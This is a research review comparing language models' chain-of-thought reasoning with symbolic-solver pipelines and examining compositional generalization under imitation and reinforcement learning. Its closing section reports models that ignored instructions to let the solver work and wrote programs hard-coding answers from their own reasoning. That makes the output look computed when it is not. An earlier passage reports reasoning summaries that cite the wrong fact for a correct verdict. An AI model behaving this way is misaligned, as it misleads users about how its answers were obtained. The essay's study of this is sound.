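A simple calculation shows why the solver's advantage grows with depth. Suppose that a model gets each inference right 98% of the time, and that one wrong inference spoils the answer. Over 17 inferences, the chance of a right answer is

0.98¹⁷ ≈ 0.71

A solver makes no inference errors, but the model has to translate every sentence. If the problem has 20 sentences and the model translates each one correctly 99% of the time, the chance of a right answer is

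0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

The solver thus exchanges errors per inference for errors per sentence. With the same 20 sentences and proofs of different lengths, the result is:

| Inferences needed | Chain of thought | Solver pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 82% |
| 10 | 82% | 82% |
| 17 | 71% | 82% |
| 30 | 55% | 82% |

The result depends heavily on the translator's accuracy. If the translator got 98% of sentences right instead of 99%, the pipeline would score 67% and lose even at 17 inferences.

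Wang and colleagues' results for chain of thought fit this pattern fairly well. If each inference were correct 95% of the time, accuracy at the five levels would be about 93%, 81%, 68%, 55% and 45%. The observed accuracy on problems with a definite answer was 92.9%, 83.3%, 67.2%, 51.0% and 36.5%, which is clearly below the predicted value only at the deepest level. Four language models classified 169 of GPT-5's wrong answers and attributed 76% to faulty inferences or misread premises, 18% to invented facts and 6% to empty or incoherent reasoning.

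The calculation doesn't account for a reasoning model's ability to notice and correct a mistake, or for the fact that a mistranslated sentence often does no harm if the proof doesn't need it. It also leaves out that problems with longer proofs usually have more sentences to translate, which helps explain why the solver pipeline's accuracy fell too.

### Large searches and unstated premises

He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, found much larger differences in both directions. (This is a different Wang.) They tested GPT-4o, which was already old when the paper appeared in December 2025 and is not a reasoning model. GPT-4o wrote its translations in Prolog or in Python with a constraint or algebra library, and could try up to ten more times if the code had a syntax error. The table gives the better of the two languages where both were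 tried:

| Test | Chain of thought | With a solver |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school problems with an input hidden | 90.3% | 87.8% |
| Grade-school problems with large numbers | 69.1% | 78.0% |
| ZebraLogic, easy | 77.9% | 96.8% |
| ZebraLogic, hard | 8.9% | 62.1% |
| EntailmentBank | 81.8% | 27.4% |

The size of the search explains the result on ZebraLogic. A puzzle with N houses and M attributes has (N!)^M possible arrangements, because each attribute's values can go to the houses in N! orders. That is 216 arrangements with three houses and three attributes, and about 10¹⁷ with six of each. The number of clues grows far more slowly. A solver assigns a value, works out what follows, and goes back if it reaches a contradiction. A model that does this in a chain of thought has to write out every attempt, and each one adds inferences that could go wrong. He and Wang found that GPT-4o seldom searched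 by trial and error and instead tried to deduce the answer directly.

Models do worse on larger puzzles even with a solver. GPT-4o with a Python constraint solver solved 75% of puzzles with four houses and four attributes but 12.5% with six of each. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) also found that solver pipelines did much worse as problems grew. Across six models and four sets of realistic constraint problems, the pipeline did worse than the model alone in 15 of the 24 combinations.

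EntailmentBank's questions, by contrast, ask whether a conclusion follows from a handful of science facts in ordinary English. A prover has little to search, but the facts often connect only through something the text leaves unsaid, which a reader supplies without noticing, as with Harry and *Walden*. One fact is that when plants absorb carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, the amount in the atmosphere falls. A prover can use this only if the translation captures the condition and words it the same way as the other facts.

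Differences in prompting make the contrast between the two tests look larger than it is. The 62.1% on hard puzzles comes from Python code and a prompt with a worked example, while on EntailmentBank GPT-4o wrote Prolog without an example. On the hard puzzles, Prolog scored 15.0% without an example and 44.0% with one. A better prompt might therefore have raised the 27.4% on EntailmentBank considerably, but the score would have had to triple to match chain of thought.

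A model can also make mistakes by assuming facts that the text doesn't state. In a ProofWriter problem from Wang and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly deduced that Bob is green, then concluded that he is not white because a person in such puzzles usually has one colour. The text doesn't say this, and a solver would not have assumed it. The correct answer was "unknown".

### Symbolic notation without a solver

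A solver pipeline makes two changes at once. The model writes in a formal notation, and a program then does the deduction. Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought, a prompting method from Nguyen and colleagues, keeps the notation but drops the solver, so it can serve as a control. The model does all the deduction itself, guided by numbered rules and a running list of facts.

With GPT-4, the results can be set beside Logic-LM's:

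| Test | Chain of thought | Notation, no solver | Logic-LM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 67.4% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| FOLIO | 67.7% | 74.5% | 78.9% |
| PrOntoQA | 91.0% | 100% | 83.2% |
| LogicalDeduction | 73.3% | 86.3% | 87.6% |

The notation alone produced about four fifths of Logic-LM's gain on ProofWriter and nine tenths on LogicalDeduction. Much of what a solver seemed to add in 2023 may therefore have come from the model working in an orderly way. The comparison is loose, however, because the figures for chain of thought and Logic-LM come from earlier papers, which used their own prompts and possibly other versions of GPT-4.

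LINC's formulas did not help without a prover, but in that case the model went straight from the formulas to a verdict. Nguyen and colleagues' notation also includes each inference step.

With newer open models, the notation again helped most on ProofWriter, where it raised Qwen3-14B's score from 62.7% to 77.0%. On FOLIO, where unstated facts matter more, it lowered the same model's score from 74.0% to 65.2%. Like He and Wang's results, this suggests that formal notation can hurt performance on natural text, with or without a solver.

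The experiment provides little evidence about reasoning models. With ordinary chain of thought, Qwen3-14B scored far below the 90.2% that Wang and colleagues measured for Qwen3-32B on the same kind of problem. The difference in size probably doesn't explain the whole gap, so Nguyen and colleagues' models may have written only short chains. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored so high on three of these four tests that there was almost no room for improvement.

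### Newer models and harder problems

By 2026, scores on ZebraLogic were also close to the maximum. In *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026) had a model translate each puzzle into an exact cover problem, in which a solver chooses from a list of options so that every required item appears exactly once. With Devstral Small 2, a 24-billion-parameter coding model, the system solved 97.9% of the 1,000 puzzles. Letting the model revise translations that allowed no solution or more than one did not increase the number of puzzles solved.

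In June 2026, the best score without a solver on ZebraLogic's public leaderboard was 91.7%, from a January 2025 version of OpenAI's o3-mini. GPT-4o reached only 71.7% with a solver in He and Wang's study, so training had overtaken the older pipeline. Newer models can probably do better than the leaderboard shows, since its top model is more than a year old.

Skaisgiris and colleagues' comparison with models working alone is unfair to reasoning models, because it limited them to 4,096 tokens of output, which a long chain of thought easily exceeds. The version of Qwen3-30B trained for long reasoning solved 35.5% of the puzzles on its own, while the version trained to answer directly solved 70.9%. On 400 larger puzzles, with up to eight houses and ten attributes, the small open model gpt-oss-20b solved 84.75% with the solver. Without it, the model solved none, because it reached its limit of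 about 30,000 tokens on every puzzle before giving an answer. The solver clearly saves a great deal of output, but the experiment doesn't show what a model could solve alone with a higher limit.

*Prove What You Can* compares the methods on five of the smaller and cheaper models of 2026, including Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The table gives their average accuracy:

| Test | Short chain of thought | Whole problem translated for Prover9 | Prover used after the model's own reasoning |
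|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 80.9% | 77.5% | 88.4% |
| ProofWriter | 87.0% | 97.2% | 96.8% |
| ProverQA, hard | 65.0% | 71.5% | 78.8% |
| PrOntoQA | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |

The first two columns show the same pattern as in 2023, with the prover helping on machine-generated text but not on FOLIO's more natural English. The system in the last column does better by using the prover selectively. The model writes out its steps and gives a verdict, which stands if it is "true" or "false". If the verdict is "uncertain", Prover9 tries to prove the statement or its negation from the premises and any of the model's steps it has verified.

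This works because the models fail by stopping too early, and the prover can often finish the proof. On ProverQA problems with a definite answer, the models wrongly answered "uncertain" 47.4% of the time and rarely gave the opposite answer. Most of the steps they wrote were valid, but their unsuccessful chains were only about half as long as the successful ones. Much of the gain came from giving the problem a second attempt with the prover, even without the model's verified steps.

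Specific training can achieve higher accuracy on ProverQA. The Qwen3-8B model that Zhang and colleagues trained solved over 90% of the hard problems without a solver, though they tested it on a different sample.

The strongest models in these comparisons still gain from tools when the search is hard enough. Pati, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MathConstraint*, set twelve models combinatorial problems, such as colouring a graph with a given number of colours. The model has to produce a solution or report correctly that none exists. With tools, it can run Python code and call constraint solvers, in up to eight rounds. Accuracy without and with tools was:

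| Model | Easier set | Harder set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.6% → 91.7% | 66.9% → 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3% → 90.2% | 42.6% → 77.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.2% → 91.4% | 51.7% → 72.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.2% → 89.8% | 18.5% → 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.7% → 71.8% | 39.5% → 41.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran without extended reasoning, gained most on the harder set, so the tools partly replaced the reasoning it did not do. GPT-5.5 gained only 4 points on the easier set but 14 on the harder one. The choice of problems may inflate the second figure, because the harder set includes only problems that at least one leading model had failed. The gains also don't isolate the effect of a logic solver, since a model can write its own search in Python. Tools lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on the easier set by 11 points.

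*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) uses problems written in Prolog, so they need no translation before a solver can run. Each problem consists of facts and rules with meaningless names, and a statement that is either provable or not, so guessing scores 50%. An ordinary Prolog interpreter answers even the largest problem in half a second.

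Eight reasoning models had to answer without a solver. All did well on shallow problems, but most were close to chance beyond a depth of 10, where depth is the length of the longest path through the proof. GPT-5.5 remained accurate to greater depths than the others, but its accuracy still fell to 67% at depth 20. Because every fact and rule is needed, and most rules have more than one condition, a proof of depth 20 takes far more than 20 inferences. The programs also grow, from about 2,500 tokens at depth 10 to 62,000 at depth 22.

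To separate the effect of text length from that of proof length, the team asked four open models questions of different depths about the same programs, each about 2,600 tokens long. The models averaged 85.5% accuracy when the answer was one of the listed facts and 68.3% at depth 10. When the program was only 133 tokens long, they found a listed fact 99.1% of the time. Long texts and long proofs therefore reduced accuracy by similar amounts.

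As the problems grew, several models increasingly answered "unprovable", much as the smaller models in *Prove What You Can* answered "uncertain". This answer was often correct for the wrong reason. To make a statement unprovable, the team had altered one of the facts it depended on. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly judged 84 statements unprovable, but the summary of its reasoning identified the missing fact in only 34 cases. In 21 others, the summary cited a fact that could be proved.

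## Does either approach handle new combinations of known rules?

No training set can contain every way of combining even a few dozen rules, so a model that reasons soundly must handle combinations it hasn't seen, an ability called compositional generalization. Test scores often reflect both this ability and others, such as handling longer problems or odd wording, and results for the two approaches look quite different depending on which ability a study measured.

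### What counts as a new combination

Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, give a strict definition. Let P be the set of basic parts, R the set of rules for combining them, and C the set of combinations. A test measures compositional generalization if

C(train) ∩ C(test) = ∅, P(test) ⊆ P(train) and R(test) ⊆ R(train).

In other words, training includes every part and every rule in the test, but none of the test's combinations.

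As an invented example, suppose a model trains only on two-step problems about Alex. In half of them, both steps apply an if–then rule: managers have access, and anyone with access may use the garage. In the other half, both steps rule out an option: Alex is a manager, an engineer or a guard, but not a guard and not an engineer. Four different tests could follow:

| Kind of test | Example | What is new |
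|---|---|---|
| New combination | Alex is a manager or an engineer, but not an engineer. All managers have access. | One step of each kind in the same problem |
| Longer problem | Eight if–then rules lead from "manager" to "may park overnight". | More steps of a known kind |
| New wording | All violins are lanterns, and all lanterns sneeze. Alex is a violin. | Only the content |
| New rule | Alex is a manager or an engineer. All managers have access, and so do all engineers. | Neither option can be ruled out, so the model has to reason by cases |

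Only the first test fits the definition. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) argues that earlier studies often confused the two. A model can solve a longer problem by repeating a familiar procedure more times, but a new combination of the same length requires a different procedure.

### Two early warnings

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022), Zhang, Li and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to judge whether a statement follows from a list of facts and if–then rules. (This is a different Zhang from the one behind the ProverQA results.) They proved that BERT can represent a correct procedure for these problems up to a certain depth, then wrote two programs to generate them. One picks facts and rules at random and works out what follows. The other first sets which statements will be true and then generates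 rules to fit.

BERT scored close to 100% on new problems from the generator it had trained on, but much lower on deep problems from the other generator. A model that had learned the rules of deduction would have done equally well on both, so BERT must have relied partly on statistical cues. One cue is the number of rules. Adding a rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so a statement in a problem with many rules is more likely to be true. The team could balance the training data to remove this cue, but there are far too many cues to remove them all at once. Testing on problems from the same generator doesn't reveal that a model relies on these cues, because they work there too.

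Saparov, Pang and colleagues (2023) reported a more mixed result in *Testing the General Deductive Reasoning Capacity of Large Language Models Using OOD Examples* ("OOD" means out of distribution, or unlike the examples given). They showed four large models of the time simple proofs in the prompt, without further training, and asked for more complicated ones. The models could combine deduction rules that the examples had shown only separately, but they had trouble with proofs longer than the examples and needed explicit demonstrations of reasoning by cases and proof by contradiction. Of the tests in the table above, the models passed the first and struggled with the second and fourth.

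### Countdown with a family of expressions held out

Park and colleagues studied new combinations under much tighter control, using a number puzzle called Countdown. The model has to reach a target by combining a few given numbers, using each once. For example, it can make 16 from 4, 3, 2 and 2 with 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. The parts are the four arithmetic operations, and the combination is the shape of the expression, called its pattern. When expressions that amount to the same calculation are merged, there are 18 patterns for three numbers and 96 for four.

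The team trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters by group-relative reinforcement learning on puzzles with three or four numbers. For the test of new combinations, they used the smallest model and left out the pattern A/B + C, along with 14 larger patterns that contain it or reduce to it once part of the sum is done. They then gave the model 1,024 attempts at each of ten puzzles for every missing pattern. The table shows how often an attempt solved the puzzle with the intended pattern, for six of the fifteen:

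| Held-out pattern | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| A/B + C/D | 0.2% | 69.9% |
| A/B + C | 1.2% | 55.0% |
| A − B/C − D | 0.3% | 49.6% |
| A/B + C + D | 0.1% | 12.9% |
| A/(B/C + D) | 0% | 4.3% |
| (A/B + C)/D | 0% | 0.2% |

Over all fifteen patterns, the average success rate rose from 0.3% to 20%, so the model learned to use expressions it had never been rewarded for using. But four patterns account for nearly four fifths of the successes, and the other eleven each stayed below 15%. With only ten puzzles per pattern, a rate of 10% could come from a single puzzle that the model solved every time. The counts may also leave out puzzles that the model solved with another pattern.

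Success depended on varied training. When Park and colleagues removed a random half of all patterns from training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model still got 68% of its attempts at four-number puzzles right, compared with 82% after training on all of them. All three runs with half the patterns succeeded, but only one of three runs with 30% did. In the failed runs, the model learned only to earn the small reward for correct formatting, not to solve the puzzles. All three runs without the hardest patterns failed the same way.

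These hard patterns put most of the other operations after the main one, as in A/(B − C/D). A model writes from left to right, so it has to choose to divide A before it has written the expression in the brackets. Among the smallest model's answers with division as the main operation, 88% were right with two numbers on each side of the division sign, 77% with three numbers before it and 61% with three after it. Park and colleagues call this a lookahead bottleneck. To test the explanation, they had the 3-billion-parameter model write each operation before both of its inputs, as in div(A, …), so that every pattern required planning ahead. The gap between the two uneven patterns mostly disappeared.

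Longer puzzles were also harder. With five numbers, the smallest model solved 68% of puzzles at least once in 32 attempts, but only 36% of its attempts were right. With six numbers, these figures fell to 41% and 10%.

### Combining remembered facts with new ones

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studied chains of facts about invented people. One example question asks for the occupation of the business partner of a newspaper's new chief editor. The accompanying text names the editor, but the model has to recall the rest from its training. Each combination is a particular sequence of two to five relations, such as "business partner of" and "occupation of".

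The team trained Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters in several ways. The basic skills were answering from memory alone and answering from the supplied text alone. The full task required both in one question. Accuracy on the full task was:

| Training | Sequences seen in training | New sequences of seen relations | Sequences with an unseen relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic skills by imitation | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
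| Full task by imitation | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |
| Full task by imitation, then by reinforcement | 80.3% | 67.5% | 31.5% |
| Basic skills by imitation, then full task by reinforcement | 83.1% | 66.3% | 48.8% |

On new combinations of familiar relations, the model trained only to imitate solutions scored 76.3%, the highest figure in that column, which does not suggest mere memorization. The comparison with the last two rows is uneven, though, because this model had about 181,000 examples of the full task to imitate. The paper's summary contrasts 90% with 18% and concludes that imitation produces memorization, but the 18% is for questions with an unseen relation, which resembles the test of a new rule.

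The paper's recommended recipe, in the last row, teaches the basic skills first and then uses reinforcement learning on the full task. Its advantage is also limited to unseen relations. On new combinations, the two recipes that end in reinforcement learning are tied within the margin of error. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the recommended recipe scored 58.8% on new combinations, and the recipe that used the full task throughout scored 71.5%. However, the recommended recipe did better with the Qwen model on long new sequences, scoring 66.7% with five relations, compared with 46.7%.

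The first row of the table is the most relevant to compositional generalization. A model that had learned both basic skills answered little more than a quarter of the new combinations correctly. Cheng and colleagues found a clear improvement after training on only 50 examples of the full task, whether the model learned from them by imitation or by reinforcement.

### Practising the parts or the whole

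He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested whether training on single operations is enough for a model to handle combinations of them. (This is a different He from the one in He and Wang.) Their tasks involve updating lists and other data structures. For example, a single operation on the list [1, 2, 3] might be to insert 4 at position 2, counting from 0, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A composed task might add two more steps, deleting the item at position 0 and then inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

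The team drew each task as a graph in which every node is one use of a skill and every arrow carries a result to the step that needs it. This separates three sources of difficulty:

- In a chain that repeats one skill, such as ten insertions, the model only has to stay correct for longer.
- In a chain that mixes insertions and deletions, it also has to switch between skills.
- In a graph that branches and merges, it has to combine results from different places in its earlier work. The task here was to split a list repeatedly into halves, summarize each half and merge the summaries.

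Researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on single operations and another on composed tasks, with the same number of training steps. The training problems had sizes from 5 to 10, and the test problems went up to size 30. Training on single operations improved performance on those operations, but helped only marginally with repeated insertions and hardly at all with mixed chains. On branching tasks, accuracy quickly fell to almost zero as the problems grew, even though the model performed each single step almost perfectly. Training on composed tasks improved performance on those tasks and generally preserved or improved performance on single operations. The result for mixed chains was the same with OLMo 3 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion).

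Branching tasks were the hardest for both copies of the model. Accuracy fell steeply as these tasks grew larger, even after training on composed tasks, which suggests that retrieving distant results is harder than working through a long chain or switching skills.

He and colleagues explain the failure of single-step training with a bound. If ε is the model's error rate on single operations, then

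P(composed task fails) ≤ C × ε,

where C depends on how well the single operations cover the situations that arise in composed tasks. For a task with T steps, C is at least T, and it equals T only if those situations are equally common in both.

An invented example shows why coverage matters. Suppose a model makes errors in 0.5% of single operations. With perfect coverage, a chain of 20 operations fails at most 10% of the time. Now suppose half the steps in the chain come just after a switch between skills, but only 5% of the single operations do. If all the model's errors occur just after a switch, its error rate there is 10%. The chain contains ten such steps, so if errors are independent, the model completes the chain only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time, despite scoring 99.5% on single operations.

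The three studies' findings are fairly consistent. In both He and colleagues' tasks and Cheng and colleagues', models that practised only the parts did not learn to combine them. The Countdown models practised combining parts from the start, and some of that ability carried over to combinations missing from their training. The models that He and colleagues trained on composed tasks also handled unfamiliar tree shapes, but the training helped only modestly with tasks that needed a new skill.

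### Does reinforcement learning create new combinations?

Fu and Liu compared imitation with reinforcement learning on four older test sets, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. SCAN translates commands into actions, so "jump twice and turn left" becomes JUMP JUMP LTURN. GeoQuery and CFQ translate English questions into database queries, and COGS translates sentences into logical formulas. After a first stage of imitation, the models learned from a reward of 1 for an exactly correct output and 0 for anything else. The table gives accuracy with imitation alone, then with reinforcement learning:

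| Test | What is new | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "turn left" | Combination | 69.0% → 71.5% | 78.1% → 79.1% |
| GeoQuery, query templates | Combination | 50.4% → 52.5% | 73.7% → 75.3% |
| CFQ, average of three versions | Combination | 81.1% → 83.1% | 78.7% → 80.5% |
| GeoQuery, longer queries | Length | 43.2% → 45.9% | 28.2% → 32.1% |
| SCAN, longer outputs | Length | 11.9% → 18.5% | 18.4% → 22.7% |

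Reinforcement learning improved accuracy every time, but by only one to three points on new combinations. The largest gains came on longer outputs, which test length more than combination, and accuracy on these remained very low. A more detailed reward, which gave partial credit for correct parts and structure, produced similar results overall. It helped Llama most on SCAN's longer outputs, where accuracy reached 23.4%.

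The wrong answers help explain the difference. On GeoQuery and CFQ, the imitating models' errors contained more of the three-symbol fragments common in the training outputs. When the combination was new, these models reused familiar phrases, much as BERT had relied on the number of rules, and reinforcement learning reduced this tendency.

Reinforcement learning may not have added any new ability, however. Given ten attempts at each of SCAN's longer problems, Llama solved 23.8% of them at least once after imitation alone, and 23.8% to 24.4% after reinforcement learning. The model could already produce the correct combinations, and reinforcement learning made it more likely to do so on the first attempt.

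Cheng and colleagues found the opposite when their model had learned the basic skills first. After reinforcement learning, it stayed well ahead of its earlier version even at 512 attempts per question, which suggests that the earlier version could hardly produce some of the right answers at all. When the model had first imitated the full task, the gap closed within about 32 attempts. The difference from Fu and Liu's result is plausible, because their models had also imitated the full task first. Reinforcement learning adds less when imitation has already taught the model how to combine the skills.

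### From small models to large ones

These experiments used models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters because small models take little compute to train repeatedly and the researchers can control their training examples, though only in the final stages of training. Qwen2.5 sometimes wrote A/B + C before any Countdown training, so the ordinary text it was trained on must have included such expressions. Cheng and colleagues invented the people in their questions, but not relations such as "spouse". Large models are trained on far more text, and nobody can say with confidence which combinations of rules are new to them. A right answer from a large model is therefore weaker evidence of compositional generalization than the same answer from a small one.

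The failures are also poor evidence about the limits of large models. In Countdown, the lookahead problem shrank as model size increased. When division was the main operation in the answer, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was 16 points less accurate if the three numbers came after the division sign rather than before it, while the 7-billion-parameter model was only 3 points less accurate. Size helped less with longer puzzles. The share of six-number puzzles solved at least once rose only from 41% to 45%.

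None of these studies started from a model with extensive training in long reasoning, and Countdown training limited each answer to 1,024 tokens. A reasoning model can try an expression, find that it doesn't work and start again, so it doesn't have to choose the right operation the first time. But longer chains also cause problems, as the declining accuracy of newer models on deep proofs showed.

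Comparisons between training methods are more likely than the scores to hold for large models. Practice on parts was not enough in two unrelated kinds of task and in several families of models. A small test by He and colleagues, using Qwen3-4B on requests for software tools, also found this. Training on requests that needed one tool call did not generalize well to requests that needed several, while training on requests that needed several worked for both.

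### What a solver pipeline still has to generalize

A solver does not learn from examples, so no combination of rules is new to it. In the invented problem about Alex that mixes the two kinds of step, the formal premises are

```
Manager(alex) ∨ Engineer(alex)
¬Engineer(alex)
∀x (Manager(x) → Access(x))
```

Z3 can prove from these that Alex has access. It would handle any other combination of rules the same way, as long as its language can express them and the search finishes in time. The language model only has to choose a suitable solver and translate the problem accurately.

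This makes many new combinations easy. If each rule has its own sentence, the model can translate the sentences one at a time, whether or not they have appeared together before. LINC, for example, did very well on ProofWriter's long lists of premises, although its prompt contained only short lists.

Combinations within a single sentence are harder. "Unless they are on leave, managers and engineers who do not work remotely have access" combines an exception, a list and a negation, and leaves unclear whether remote managers have access. A model might translate each construction correctly on its own but misplace the brackets when combining them. Nested conditions and exceptions were also common among the Texas rules that Amrollahi and colleagues' repair system could not fix.

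Fu and Liu's experiments provide some evidence about this step, since GeoQuery, CFQ and COGS all test translation from English into a formal language. Their models trained with reinforcement learning still mistranslated 17% to 20% of CFQ's new combinations and 25% to 48% of GeoQuery's. Larger models probably translate better, but a pipeline still needs compositional generalization.

### Familiar logic with unfamiliar words

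In *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems*, Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann (2025) tested whether a pipeline handles unusual content better. They used 81 FOLIO problems and what the paper calls a counterfactual version of each, in which other researchers had replaced key nouns with implausible ones but kept the logic the same. The counterfactual versions therefore test new wording rather than new combinations of rules.

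The team compared LINC with chain of thought on five open models, using a majority vote of ten attempts for both methods. The table gives accuracy on the original problems, then on the altered ones:

| Model | Chain of thought | LINC |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 0.3 7B | 87.7% → 61.7% | 60.5% → 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% → 72.8% | 60.5% → 55.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.7% → 86.4% | 66.7% → 66.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.6% → 90.1% | 69.1% → 66.7% |
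| Qwen2.5 32B | 88.9% → 90.1% | 70.4% → 74.1% |

LINC's accuracy never changed by more than about five points (four problems), while chain of thought's accuracy dropped sharply with Mistral and Llama. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the pipeline is more robust but less accurate. That is true on average, but chain of thought was just as steady with the other three models. It also scored higher than LINC on the altered problems with every model, including Mistral and Llama.

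The pipeline's weakness was translating text into formulas. When Bansal and colleagues had the models reason about each premise before writing its formula, accuracy on the full FOLIO test rose for all five models. Llama's accuracy rose from 58.3% to 68.1%. Ordinary chain of thought still did better, at 70.6% with Llama.

### Choosing the solver

Logic-LM's developers chose a solver for each test set in advance, but a pipeline that receives unsorted problems has to make that choice itself. Xu, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) built such a pipeline in *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition*. A language model splits the input into separate problems and labels each by the type of reasoning it needs. The system then translates each problem for the matching solver: Pyke for if–then rules, Prover9 for first-order logic, Z3 for clinical trial criteria, or the constraint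 solver MiniZinc for ordering puzzles.

On a mixture of five test sets, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, chose the expected solver 98.0% of the time. Accuracy fell from 92.1% to 29.0% when the team assigned solvers at random. The system often misclassified ordering puzzles with three objects but rarely those with five or seven, probably because a longer description gives more clues to the type of problem.

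GPT-4o alone got 65.1% of the mixture right with chain of thought, and at best 75.1% when the prompt named the type of reasoning. But the pipeline's advantage may be exaggerated, because GPT-4o's chain-of-thought score on ProofWriter was only 43.5%, while the older GPT-4 scored about 68% in Logic-LM's tests. On FOLIO, the pipeline scored 69.1%, lower than the 76.0% GPT-4o alone reached when the prompt named the type of reasoning, which fits the usual pattern for natural English.

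In a harder test, Xu and colleagues put three randomly chosen problems into one prompt and counted the result as correct only if all three answers were right. The pipeline scored 54.4% and chain of thought 27.3%. The paper presents this as evidence that composing solvers makes reasoning on mixed problems more robust. But the three problems are unrelated, so no answer depends on another, and even a system that gained nothing from handling them together would have a predictable score. If a system gets one problem right with probability p, it should get three right with probability p³:

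| Method with GPT-4o | One problem | Three problems, predicted | Three problems, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 65.1% | 27.6% | 27.3% |
| Symbolic chain of thought, with the type of reasoning named | 68.4% | 32.0% | 38.2% |
| Solver pipeline | 92.1% | 78.1% | 54.4% |

Chain of thought did almost exactly as well as predicted, so combining the problems did not hurt its performance. The pipeline scored 24 points lower than predicted. Its lead therefore comes from being better at single problems, and it lost part of that lead when it had to handle several at once. The most likely cause is the first stage, where a mistake in splitting up the prompt can make more than one answer wrong.

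The smaller models were much better at choosing a solver than at writing input for it. Qwen2.5 7B picked the right solver 97.7% of the time, almost as often as GPT-4o, but the pipeline answered only 12.6% of the problems correctly because most of the model's formalizations were invalid. Training the model on about 5,000 of GPT-4o's translations raised that to 50.1%, still below the 60.8% it scored with ordinary chain of thought, without a solver or additional training.

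## Do models leave the reasoning to the solver, and can training make them?

In a solver pipeline, the model is supposed to translate the problem and leave solving it to the solver. But many translators are now reasoning models, which can solve the problem in their chain of thought before they write the program. In the seating puzzle, a model might reason that Cem can't have seat 1 and that Ben needs someone on his left, so Ana must have seat 1. It could then still write constraints for Z3, or it could write a program that just prints "Ana: seat 1".

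*Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens. It defines solver-like behavior as any text in the chain of thought that assigns, tests or rules out values for the problem's unknowns. Restating the conditions, designing the code and interpreting an ambiguous sentence don't count, because they are part of translating.

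### Solving the problem before writing the program

The team used three reasoning models whose full chains of thought are visible: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B. Closed models such as Claude and GPT-5 return at most a summary. The three models translated 100 problems from each of four sets into programs: finding a free slot in several calendars, planning a day of meetings across a city, ZebraLogic puzzles, and BlocksWorld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks. Some programs were in plain Python, and the rest were declarative descriptions that Z3 or a planning program then solved. In most prompts, the team told the models to let the program solve the problem instead of solving it in prose.

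Another language model labelled each paragraph of the 2,000 outputs, and its labels matched a human's on 103 of 110 sampled paragraphs. It found solver-like behavior in 85% of the chains of thought, and that behavior took up 24% of the tokens in those chains. In 77% of the chains, the model being tested had a complete answer before it wrote the program.

On the day-planning problems, the models used about 3,900 tokens on solver-like behavior for the smallest third of the problems and 11,000 for the largest third, so they did the most solving where a solver would have saved the most work. Most of this effort was redundant, because the program usually computed the answer from scratch. When such a program and the chain of thought both gave a complete answer, the two answers were identical 88% of the time.

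More solving in the chain of thought didn't make the program more or less likely to be correct. But programs crashed more often after chains with no solver-like behavior (25%, against 12%), so working through a problem may help a model write code that runs.

The choice of language had a larger effect. On the day-planning problems, the solver-like share of the text was 20 percentage points higher with Python than with Z3. Z3 searches for the order of the meetings by itself, but in Python the model has to program that search, and it often chose an order in its chain of thought instead.

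### Programs that copy the answer

Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 (9%) took some or all of the answer from the chain of thought. Of these, 47 hard-coded the answer and printed it without computing anything. One consists of a list of four sentences, ending with "You meet Robert from 11:15AM to 1:15PM", and a command to print the list. Another 88 computed the answer but with some decisions already fixed, such as whom to meet first. The remaining 28 searched for an answer, but used an order or tie-break chosen to produce the one the model already had.

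The usual way to score a pipeline is to run the program and check its output. Amonkar and colleagues compared the outputs with the answers in the chains of thought:

| Program | Correct when the chain's answer was right | Correct when the chain's answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prints the answer | 26 of 26 | 0 of 19 |
| Computes the answer afresh | at least 93% | 32% of 84 |

When the chain of thought is right, programs that hard-code its answer and programs that search for a solution both score well, so the score can't be used to tell them apart. A hard-coded answer has no more support than the chain of thought it came from, but a user who sees the program run without errors may assume that it has more.

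The zero in the table is true almost by definition, because a program with a wrong answer hard-coded into it will output that answer. The 32% is more informative because it shows how often a fresh computation can correct the model's own mistake. But it is only a rough guide to how much hard-coding reduces accuracy, because 40 of the 47 hard-coded programs came from one model, GPT-OSS, writing Python for the day-planning problems.

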